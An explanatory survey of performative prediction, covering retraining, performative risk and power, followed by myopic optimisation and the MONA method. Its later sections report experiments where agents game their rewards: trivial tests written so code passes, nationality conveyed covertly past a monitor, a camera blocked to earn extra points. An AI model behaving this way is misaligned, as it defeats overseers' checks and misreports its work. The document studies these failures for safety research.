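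Perdomo and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning also fits the framework if one data point is a whole sequence of states and actions. Repeated risk minimisation then means collecting a batch of experience under the current policy and finding the best policy for that batch offline. In *performative reinforcement learning*, deploying a policy also changes the environment's rules, which determine the states and rewards that follow each action. Retraining treats these rules as fixed, but the learner can still optimise its long-run reward under them. A recommender trained this way would get no credit for changing how readers respond to articles in general, but it would get full credit for moving a reader into a state that earns more clicks later. A stable policy can therefore still steer readers to earn more clicks.

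### Stability without conditions on the data

Farina and Perdomo weaken the stability requirement, which lets them drop every condition on how the data respond to the model. They start from online learning, in which a learner chooses a model in each round and then incurs a loss. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round falls to zero however the losses are chosen.

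Their theorem concerns the uniform mixture over the models that such an algorithm deploys in T rounds. To use the mixture, one draws one of these models at random, and people respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data that the drawn models produce. The theorem guarantees stability up to an error of the regret divided by T, in expectation over the sampled data.

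The proof compares the deployed models with any fixed alternative. On the sampled data, regret limits how much better the alternative can do. The differences between expected and sampled losses average to zero because each sample comes from the distribution that the current model produced. Neither step depends on how D(θ) varies with θ. No-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who picks the loss after seeing the model, so they also cover people who respond to the model.

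Gradient descent qualifies for any convex loss with bounded gradients, if the permitted models form a bounded convex set and the step size falls at a suitable rate. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, or nearly as fast as 1/T if the loss is strongly convex. Retraining also qualifies for strongly convex losses, if developers fit each model to all the data collected so far, not just the latest batch. In the example where the outcome jumps at ½, retraining on all the data approaches ½ instead of alternating between 0 and 1. In the rotation with ρ = 1, retraining on the latest batch has an average loss of 1 per round, while the fixed model θ = 0 would have averaged ½ on the same data. The cycle therefore has regret, and the mixture of its four models is not stable.

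Randomising is hard to avoid in general, because a single stable model may not exist or may be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding one is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even if the loss is well behaved. The problem is then at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

They extend the result to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. The guarantee is then that no fixed model would have had a lower average loss than the sequence of deployed models on the data that the sequence produced. This comparison leaves out the data that the fixed model would have produced if deployed from the start. A recommender that gradually made its readers extreme and predicted them well at every stage would satisfy this guarantee. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions on the data would also make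 stable solutions optimal.

### How far the data can travel

Farina and Perdomo argue that their result helps explain why common learning algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. They use "runaway" to mean that developers have to keep replacing the model because it no longer fits. The data can still change a lot before the replacements stop.

In the video app, the stable prediction is 1/(1 − ε) hours. Someone who would watch one hour a week without a queue watches 2 hours at the stable point if ε = 0.5, 10 if ε = 0.9 and 100 if ε = 0.99. All three cases meet the conditions of the convergence theorem, and no update contains a reward for increasing the hours. Each round corrects the prediction to match what the person watched, and the longer queue then raises the hours again.

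Above the threshold, a limit on the predictions can create a stable point. If ε = 2 and the app may predict at most 40 hours, retraining from zero gives predictions of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and then 40 hours. The prediction stays at 40 because that is the closest permitted value to the 81 hours the person now watches. This outcome also meets the no-regret definition of stability.

In this case, keeping the steering term would have protected the viewer. The performative risk is (1 + θ)², which is lowest at a prediction of zero, where the person watches for one hour. A learner that followed the full gradient would keep its prediction low because a longer queue makes viewing harder to predict. In the counterexample from Miller and colleagues, by contrast, the steering term pushes the data to the edge of the range. Whether a stopped gradient reduces the shift therefore depends on the direction of the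 steering term. A developer who wants to limit the shift has to measure and constrain it separately.

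## Minimising the loss after deployment, shift included

Retraining can settle at a model that performs badly, and in one counterexample it settles at the worst possible model. Several groups therefore stopped looking for stable points and tried to minimise performative risk directly, which they argue is the loss an institution incurs once it deploys a model. A problem that has an optimum may also have no stable point, or have one that retraining never reaches.

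Miller and colleagues give an example in which retraining ignores the model's influence completely. Suppose an outcome averages 10 whatever the forecast, but its standard deviation is twice the forecast. Retraining moves to a forecast of 10 after one round and stays there, with an expected squared error of 400. The optimal forecast is 2, which misses the average by 8 but makes the outcomes scatter much less, so the expected squared error is 80.

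In another of their examples, the average outcome always equals the prediction, and the scatter grows in proportion to it. Every model is stable, so retraining keeps whichever one it starts with, although predictions of 10 have a hundred times the loss of predictions of 1. The optimum is to predict zero, because the outcome is then always zero. Miller and colleagues use this to show that a stable model can still perform badly, and they compare the example to a student who studies less after a low exam mark is predicted. But if the outcome here were an exam mark, the optimal model would predict zero for every student, and every student would then score zero.

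To find the optimum, a learner needs the steering term that retraining omits. Researchers have recovered it by comparing past deployments, by fitting a model of the distribution map, and by testing which deployments have the lowest loss.

### Comparing past deployments

Performative gradient descent, an algorithm by Izzo and colleagues, requires developers to know the general form of the data distribution, but not how it depends on the model. For example, they may know that viewing hours follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread around an average f(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, without knowing the function f.

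1. Deploy a few models in turn, updating each on the fitting term alone, and estimate f(θ) from the data that each one produces.
2. Estimate the slope of f by comparing the changes in f(θ) with the changes in θ.
3. Combine this slope with the known form of the distribution to calculate the steering term.
4. Add the fitting term, take a step, deploy the new model and return to step 2.

In the video app with ε = 2, the person watches 1 + 2θ hours on average, and retraining raises the prediction to its limit of 40. If the prediction starts at zero and the step size is 0.1, the fitting term of −2 raises the prediction to 0.2 hours. Average viewing then rises from 1 to 1.4 hours, so the estimated slope is 0.4/0.2 = 2. At the new prediction the fitting term is −2.4 and the steering term is +4.8, so the next step returns the prediction to zero, where performative risk is lowest.

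The algorithm needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which rules out large neural networks. The past models must also differ enough for their effects to stand out from noise, but not so much that the slope between them is a poor estimate of the slope at the current model. For most of the paper, Izzo and colleagues assume a mixture of normal distributions in which only the averages move. This version can represent readers whose interests drift, but it cannot directly represent a group of readers leaving, because the size of each group is fixed.

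### Fitting a model of the shift

Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for cases where deployment adds the same amount to everyone's data, so that z = z₀ + μθ. Here z₀ is a person's data without the model's influence, and μ is an unknown matrix. In the first stage, developers deploy randomly chosen models, observe the data and estimate μ by least squares. They then deploy the model θ = 0, which has no influence under this assumption, to collect samples of z₀. In the second stage, they minimise the average of ℓ(z₀ + μ̂θ; θ) over these samples, where μ̂ is the estimate of μ. This average accounts for the steering term through μ̂, and minimising it requires no further deployments.

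Deploying random models to real people may be unacceptable, so it matters whether developers can learn the shift from data they already have. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang study this question in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), for predictions that affect outcomes but not people's features. They train a second model that predicts outcomes from both the features and the recorded prediction. In general, this fails if the prediction is a fixed function of the features. Suppose every prediction is 2x and every outcome is 3x, where x is a person's feature. The predictions may have had no effect, or each unit of prediction may have added one unit to an outcome that would otherwise have been x. Both explanations fit the data, but they imply different outcomes under a new model.

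The paper identifies three circumstances that can separate the two: some randomness in the predictions, a deployed model more complex than the true relation between features and outcomes, or predictions that take only a few distinct values. In each case developers must have recorded the predictions.

A wrong model of the shift leaves an error that more data will not remove. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic showing that an imperfect model can still beat methods that assume less, if the error is small and data are scarce.

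### Trying out deployments

Derivative-free search needs no model of the data. Developers deploy slightly altered versions of the current model, measure the loss of each and move towards the better ones. For the biased coin with μ = ε = 0.2, developers at the stable point θ = 0.25 could try 0.20 and 0.30. The losses after deployment are 0.194 and 0.184, so the estimated slope is −0.010/0.10 = −0.1. The fitting term is zero at the stable point, so this slope is exactly the steering term, which the developers have found without knowing that the forecast influences the coin.

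With d parameters, the standard method changes all of them at once in a random direction u of length 1 and uses

∇PR(θ) ≈ (d/δ) E[PR(θ + δu) u],

where δ is the size of the change. To come within Δ of the lowest risk, the number of samples grows roughly as d²/Δ², compared with d/Δ for the two-stage method when the data have about as many dimensions as the model. With 100 parameters and Δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 100 million samples instead of 10,000.

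Miller and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated credit market. The two-stage method converged within a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. When applicants responded very strongly, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, but derivative-free search never reached useful accuracy despite extensive tuning. When the response was weak, both did clearly better than retraining. The simulated applicants shifted their features by exactly εθ, as the two-stage method assumes, so the experiment does not test how well the method works when people respond differently.

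Bandit methods search the whole range of models instead of moving step by step. The name comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues made use of the whole dataset that a deployment reveals, on which developers can evaluate any other model. Only the effect of the shift remains uncertain, and the sensitivity ε limits that effect.

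At the coin's stable point, for example, a forecast of 20% heads would have a loss of 0.49 on the current coin. Switching to that forecast lowers θ by 0.55, which can change the coin's chance of heads by at most 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 and therefore the squared error by at most 0.11. The loss after deployment would be at least 0.38, about twice the present 0.1875, so developers can reject the forecast without trying it if they have a reliable upper limit on ε.

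### When a local search finds the optimum

Performative gradient descent and derivative-free search follow the slope of the performative risk, so they can get stuck in a poor local minimum unless that risk is convex. A convex loss does not guarantee that the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues prove that, under an assumption they call *mixture dominance*, it is convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), which is half the threshold for retraining to converge.

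Mixture dominance concerns how the data respond to the deployed model while the model being evaluated stays fixed. If a third model's parameters are a weighted average of two others', the evaluated model's loss on the third model's data must be no higher than the same weighted average of its losses on the other two models' data. In other words, DPR(θ, θ′) must be convex in θ. This holds, for example, if the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes linearly with θ.

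The factor of two comes from the curvature of DPR(θ, θ), which has three parts. Fitting the model to fixed data contributes at least γ. The data's response to the model contributes at least zero, because of mixture dominance. The interaction between the fit and the response counts twice and can subtract up to εβ each time, so the total is at least γ − 2εβ.

For the biased coin, the threshold is ε = 0.5. Suppose ε is 0.6, the coin's own chance of heads is 55%, and forecasts are limited to between 0% and 100%. Retraining still converges, and its final forecast of 62.5% is accurate. But the performative risk now peaks at a forecast of 25%. A search that starts above 25% ends at a forecast of 100%, where the actual chance of heads is 85% and the loss is 0.15. A search that starts below 25% ends at a forecast of 0%, where the actual chance is 25% and the loss is 0.25.

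The threshold is sufficient but not always necessary. In the video app, for instance, the performative risk is convex no matter how strongly the queue affects viewing.

Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, study problems where the loss after deployment has several local minima. They simulate a company whose hiring affects who applies later. If one group makes up less than 30% of hires, fewer of its members apply in the next round, and if it makes up more, its share of applicants rises towards a half. The company updates its hiring model on the fitting term alone. After 300 rounds the model gives group membership almost no weight, whether or not the company initially favoured the group, but if it did not, few of the group's members still apply. An audit of only the final model would miss this difference.

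### What the optimum does to forecasts and outcomes

All of these methods reward shifting the data whenever that lowers the loss. Suppose a news recommender's loss falls when its articles become more sensational, because erratic readers, who are hard to predict, leave. This effect could show up in the past deployments used by performative gradient descent, in the two-stage method's model of the readers, or in the lower loss of the more sensational versions in trial deployments. Each method would favour sensational articles, provided its assumptions allow for readers leaving. These methods reveal an incentive that retraining on the latest batch hides. Developers who estimate the steering term separately can at least inspect it, whereas derivative-free search gives them only the total slope.

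*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) calculates how minimising performative risk affects forecasts of a yes-or-no event. In its model, α measures the forecast's influence on the actual chance of the event. A positive α pulls the actual chance towards the forecast, as when a placebo effect makes a drug work better. A negative α means that people act against the forecast, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app calls clear. The paper compares the forecast that minimises performative risk with a naive forecast that repeats the last observed chance. It measures the *bias*, the forecast minus the actual chance, and the *shift*, how far the actual chance has moved from what it would be without the forecast's influence.

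The table applies their formulas to an event that would have a 70% chance of happening if forecasts had no influence. People respond to each forecast, and the outcome then determines its score.

| Influence α | Method | Forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Naive | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | Minimises performative risk | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.207 |
| 0.4 | Naive | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
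| 0.4 | Minimises performative risk | 100% | 82% | 0.180 |
| −0.2 | Naive | 70% | 62% | 0.242 |
| −0.2 | Minimises performative risk | 61.4% | 63.7% | 0.232 |

When α is positive, the naive forecast matches the true chance and leaves it unchanged, while the optimal forecast is exaggerated and pushes the chance further from even odds. At α = 0.4, a drug company that minimised this loss would claim that a drug with a 70% cure rate always works. When α is negative, the optimal forecast has less bias and causes less shift than the naive one, so minimising performative risk does not always increase these side effects. Over many rounds, however, the naive forecast becomes accurate in both cases, while the optimal one remains biased.

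The timing of the score also matters. If developers score each forecast before people respond to it, and only one round counts, the best forecast is honest. With two rounds, the learner can gain by accepting a worse score in the first, because the first forecast can make the second outcome easier to predict. If α = 0.2 and the second round counts 90% as much as the first, the best first forecast is 73.7% when the chance is 70%, and the best second forecast is honest.

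These results assume the forecaster knows how people respond. Tsoy and colleagues also simulated a learner that did not know this. It made random forecasts of 0% or 100% for four rounds, estimated the response from the outcomes, and soon converged to the biased forecasts the theory predicts. Their model covers only a single yes-or-no event with a linear response, although they expect the preference for predictable outcomes to carry over to other settings.

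Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the bias does not come from a badly chosen measure of accuracy. The optimal forecasts at α = 0.2 and α = −0.2 miss the truth by 5.3 and 2.3 percentage points, exactly the limit that Oesterheld and colleagues proved for squared error. They also showed that using another proper scoring rule would not generally remove the bias.

### Putting a price on the shift

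Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a lender may want a low default rate as well as accurate predictions of default. They suggest adding a penalty to the loss, such as the squared distance between each person's data z and a target z*. In the settings they analyse, this keeps the performative risk convex. The penalty depends only on the data, which retraining treats as fixed, so retraining would ignore it. Only a learner that anticipates its influence on the data can respond to the penalty, which is an advantage of the optimum over the stable point.

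But the penalty has to match the kind of shift. If deployment adds the same amount to everyone's data, the scatter stays constant and the penalty pulls the average towards the target. With yes-or-no outcomes, the penalty can push the average away from the target. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the target is 0.7 to keep the coin at its original 70%, heads incurs a penalty of 0.09 and tails 0.49, so the learner reduces the penalty by making heads more common. At full weight, the penalty raises the optimal forecast from 83% to 90% and the actual chance of heads from 77% to 78%.

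A penalty on the squared gap between the actual chance and 70% reduces the shift. With a weight of 5, the optimal forecast is 75%, which matches the actual chance. With a weight of 10, the optimal forecast is 70%, which understates the actual chance of 74%. Only a forecast of 50% would leave this coin at 70%, and that forecast carries no information. Developers therefore have to decide how much accuracy to give up, and they need to know what the chance would have been without the system. They must also anticipate every change that matters, since the penalty doesn't discourage any change they leave out of it.

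### Wanted steering and the power to steer

Some deployments are meant to change outcomes. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, schools that predict which students may not graduate want to prove those predictions wrong by giving the students extra help. A method that prevented the predictions from having any effect would defeat their purpose. But as with the bank run, prediction loss does not distinguish good outcomes from equally predictable bad ones. It falls by the same amount whether a student's chance of graduating drops from 50% to 20% or rises from 50% to 80%. Schools that want more graduates therefore have to use an objective that rewards graduation.

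How much a firm can gain from steering also depends on its reach. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner defined *performative power* in 2022 to measure this. For each action a firm could take, such as changing its ranking algorithm, one averages how far the action would move each participant's data. Performative power is the largest such average:

P = sup over actions f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

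where z(u) is the data of participant u under current conditions and z_f(u) the data if the firm took action f.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that performative power, P, limits the benefit of steering. If a firm fits a model to current data in the ordinary way, the model's performative risk exceeds the optimum's by at most a constant times P. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by anticipating its influence. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase it, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. Competition could weaken the incentive to steer without any change to the training algorithm, although real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes.

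Researchers can estimate a lower limit on performative power by experiment. In a randomised study using a browser extension, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that consistently ranking a search result lower could divert as much as 66% of the traffic it would have received in first place. They supposed that a shopping site gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, that 70% of those arrive while it ranks in the top two results, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than in first place. Google could then influence about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 66%, or 30%, of the site's search traffic. The 66% comes from the experiment, but the other figures are partly illustrative assumptions.

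A low estimate would not show that a firm has little power, because some untested action might move people further. The definition also covers an action at a fixed point in time, so a short experiment would miss changes in taste that happen over a year. Power here means what a firm could do, whatever objective it trains on, so a search engine that dropped the steering term from its training would still have as much power to redirect traffic.

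## Myopic optimisation

A system that acts repeatedly can reduce its later losses by changing what it acts on. Suppose a recommender chooses articles for a reader on two successive days. The derivative of its total loss with respect to the first day's choice, a₁, includes the product (∂ℓ₂/∂s) s′(a₁), where ℓ₂ is the second day's loss and s is the reader's state on that day. This product favours first-day choices that change the reader in ways that reduce the second day's loss. Myopic optimisation removes it by training each action only on the loss from its own step.

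In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. Ordinary training looks for a policy that makes the following sum as large as possible at every step i:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to zero, which leaves only the immediate reward r(sᵢ, aᵢ).

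Suppose a balanced article earns 0.6 clicks today and leaves the reader unchanged, so tomorrow's article also earns 0.6. A sensational article earns only 0.5 today but raises tomorrow's clicks to 0.9. With discount factor γ, the balanced article is worth 0.6 + 0.6γ over the two days and the sensational one 0.5 + 0.9γ, so ordinary training favours the sensational article once γ exceeds one third. Myopic training, which sets γ = 0, favours the balanced one. But if the sensational article earned 0.7 clicks today, a myopic recommender would also choose it, and the reader would change just as much.

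A learner with a discount of zero (γ = 0) is still rewarded for influence that takes effect within the step. In the biased coin example, the forecast influences the same toss that determines its score, so a learner that tries out forecasts and reinforces those with the lowest loss would still move towards the exaggerated forecast of 83%. A stopped gradient removes this reward because it treats the outcome as fixed. A discount of zero also does not guarantee myopic behaviour in practice, since some of the myopic learners that Krueger and colleagues tested still gave up immediate reward for later reward.

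### Myopic training and myopic thinking

A model can reason about the future even if its training objective covers only the current step. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three properties that people call myopia. A model is cognitively myopic if it does not consider the future at all, and value-myopic if it cares only about its next prediction or reward. It is consequence-blind if it chooses without regard to the effects of its choice.

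Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, but this doesn't make them cognitively myopic. For instance, working out how the opponent would reply helps a model predict the next move in a recorded chess game.

It doesn't make them value-myopic either. When a model predicts a later token, it can reuse intermediate results from earlier in the text, and training adjusts the earlier computation to make those results useful. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts to retrieve facts about the tower, although the next word is probably "is". Developers can prevent this adjustment by stopping the gradient between positions in the text. The essay describes informal experiments with four ordinary and four modified models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The modification reduced performance slightly in the smallest model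 and more in the larger ones, but the essay gives no figures.

Training on existing human text is consequence-blind because no prediction can change text that people have already written. The model therefore gets no reward for making later text easier to predict, even though it plans ahead. Training becomes less consequence-blind once the data include text that earlier models wrote or influenced.

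### Adding an overseer's forecast

An agent with a discount factor of zero has no reason to take a useful first step that earns no reward by itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy developed at Google DeepMind, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer, either a person or a model, forecasts how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent receives this forecast as part of its immediate reward.

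The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. A single-step hack needs only one undesired action, while a multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which earns the high reward alone. Multi-step hacks are often harder to detect because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

The agent's policy chooses the action that maximises

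rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ the approval. In the recommender example, suppose the sensational article earns 0.7 clicks today and the balanced one 0.6. If the overseer expects the sensational article to harm the reader's habits and rates it −0.3, with zero for the balanced one, the totals are 0.4 and 0.6 and the agent shows the balanced article. If the overseer foresees no harm and rates both at zero, the agent shows the sensational article and the reader changes. But the agent chooses it for today's clicks, and gains nothing from the extra clicks that the change brings tomorrow.

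Developers train a neural network this way by running the agent through whole tasks, splitting the records into single steps, adding the approval to each step's reward and applying an ordinary training algorithm. The update treats the visited states as given, which has the same effect as stopping the gradient through the state of the world. However, the agent's actions still determine which states appear in the next batch.

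### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the method with causal influence diagrams, where a control incentive over a variable requires a path from the action through that variable to the objective. In their diagram, sᵢ is the state that results from the action aᵢ. Their Theorem 3.1 makes two claims about an agent taking this action:

- Under MONA, the agent has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not over any later state or reward.
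- Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has a control incentive over sᵢ, the current reward and every later state and reward.

The proof traces paths along the arrows of the causal diagram. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path leads from the action through each successive state to every later reward, and all these rewards count towards the objective. Under MONA, only the current reward and approval count towards the objective for aᵢ, and no path leads to them from a later state or reward.

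The agent can still gain by manipulating the approval of its current step, for example by convincing a human rater that a bad action will turn out well. But it gains nothing from using that step to prepare to mislead the rater later.

The theorem assumes that approval does not depend on later states. If the overseer waits to see what happens before rating an action, the diagram needs an arrow from the later states to the approval, and the agent regains its incentive to control those states.

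The theorem also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks by the agent. An action that looks good by itself may happen to set one up, and the agent can then carry it out. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a training process that searches for hacks.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Both methods received the same rewards, but MONA did not use later rewards to train earlier actions.

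In the first setting, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward came from a fixed copy of the model, which rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The second reward, which counted ten times as much, was mainly the share of the tests that the program passed. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained each method with ten random seeds.

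The ordinary agents learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. These agents earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests, on which the MONA agents did better despite earning a lower measured reward.

The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems so well that training would otherwise have taught it little. Without this instruction, ordinary training still produced the hack, but the model learned nothing new with MONA. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MONA avoids the hack than that it improves a model that already programs well.

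In the second setting, the same language model decided on synthetic loan applications. It first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

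Across five seeds, the ordinary agents exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality in a form the monitor did not recognise. When the team changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, which confirmed that nationality affected their decisions. The MONA agents scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the change did not affect them.

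The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. When the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign in one run, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, the ordinary agent still conveyed it covertly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for each move. It was meant to push in only one box, and the camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in. But the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The second box earned the agent as many points as it would lose in 100 moves, and an episode lasted at most 50 moves, so the hack increased the agent's total reward whenever the agent could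 complete it.

Here the team could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised. They calculated approval from a policy that pushed in only one box, and added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. An agent that optimised one step ahead did not learn to block the camera, but blocking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

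Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval. This fits the intended design, in which the short horizon prevents the hack and the agent learns the task from approval.

MONA might have succeeded only because the agents never discovered the hack. To test this, the team initialised a neural network with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the behaviour, with similar results in all three trials. A short horizon therefore affects which behaviours training reinforces, as well as which ones the agent tries.

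Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published results for neural networks in this grid by reanalysing the data released by the original team. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not retrain the networks at full length, so this comparison is not an independent replication.

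Farquhar and colleagues also tried to build a setting in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but the results were inconclusive. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

### Where the approval comes from

An overseer could judge actions more accurately by looking at their results, but this can bring the hacks back. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to influence the frozen model instead, and nationality affected the decisions again. Similarly, an overseer who rated today's article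 by next month's clicks would again reward a recommender for changing readers.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, from roughly the safest to the least safe.

| Source of approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task | The agent is limited to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next | The overseer may misjudge the action |
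| The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward obtained | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
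| The agent finishes the task in reality | The method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. They support the order mostly with argument. The loan variant supports the warning about letting someone else finish the task, but they left a full comparison to later work.

Heath began such a comparison in the camera grid. He trained one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best reported agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly used a single seed. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so the result gives little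 evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

### The length of a step and the cost of foresight

MONA does not protect against hacks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored answers. A chatbot can also flatter its user within a single response.

Developers decide what counts as a single step. If a recommender's step is one article, it gets no reward for gradually changing a user's taste, because the change takes many steps. If the step is a month of articles, the whole change can happen within one step and is rewarded again. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

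Developers can also let the agent optimise over a window of M steps and add the overseer's approval at the end. An action's score then excludes rewards beyond the window, whereas a discount only shrinks them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still counts for 35% of its value. If the window is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still influence an action indirectly, because the action's score depends on what the agent does in the rest of the window, and training adapts those later actions to rewards beyond the first action's window.

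The drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

The agent can surpass an expert even if the overseer is imperfect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval of an action equals the reward an expert would collect after it, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert's, because it improves on the expert's choice at each step. If the approval instead equals the reward from the best possible continuation, the policy is optimal.

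Both proofs measure success by the environment's reward. In the camera grid, the agent receives this reward for both boxes, so approval based on the best continuation would favour blocking the camera. The team avoided this by calculating approval from the intended reward. The method's safety therefore depends on the overseer's preferences as well as foresight.

### Ngo's objections

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes supervision much harder without a matching gain in safety. When an agent sends an email, for example, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and the training algorithm passes the credit back to the email. A myopic trainer has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

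He also argued that approval has no special status, because any approval function can be rewritten as an ordinary reward. Let M(s, a) be the approval of action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. An ordinary agent with discount γ and the reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, has the same optimal policy as a myopic agent trained on M. For example, if an action has an approval of 5, the best next action has 4 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. The ordinary agent adds 0.9 × 4 for the future and values the action at 5 again.

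Defenders of myopic training accept the equation but doubt that it matters in practice. They argue that nobody would find this reward without first having the approval, and that converting the approval into a reward would make the agent work out again which actions deserve credit. They also think errors in approval are less dangerous. A small mistake in a reward for long-run results can give an agent a reason to gain power or resources, whereas a person who rates each action can refuse to approve such steps.

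Ngo replied that a supervisor who notices an attempt to gain power could penalise it under either method. A supervisor who wants an agent that achieves long-term goals will also have to approve actions that help it do so, and gaining power is often one of them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. The defenders think people often can, especially if other AI systems help the supervisor remain more capable than the agent.

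Both sides agree that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks myopically. If the ratings perfectly reflect long-run consequences, an agent has to reason about those consequences to predict the ratings. Both sides also agree that an overseer who rates actions after seeing the whole sequence can reward manipulation. If a series of actions misleads the overseer about the final state, the overseer will approve of every action that led there. The loan experiment with the frozen model later showed a similar failure.

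The MONA experiments address only part of Ngo's case. They show that the same step-by-step ratings can lead to reward hacking under ordinary training but not under myopic training, so the optimisation horizon matters even when the supervision does not change. But the two language-model tasks had only two steps, and their overseers needed little foresight. Ngo's doubts about the burden of myopic training apply most strongly to long tasks, where it is hard to tell which early actions will be useful.

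Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was "probably unnecessary" for current systems, and recommended improving monitoring first. They warned against using a monitor's findings as a reward in ordinary training, because the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour. They would consider MONA earlier if developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust the monitor to catch them all.

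They gave this advice because the systems of the time could do only limited harm. If an agent caused serious harm, that reason would weaken, but the harm would count in favour of MONA only if rewards for later steps had taught the agent the harmful behaviour.

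## Decoupled approval

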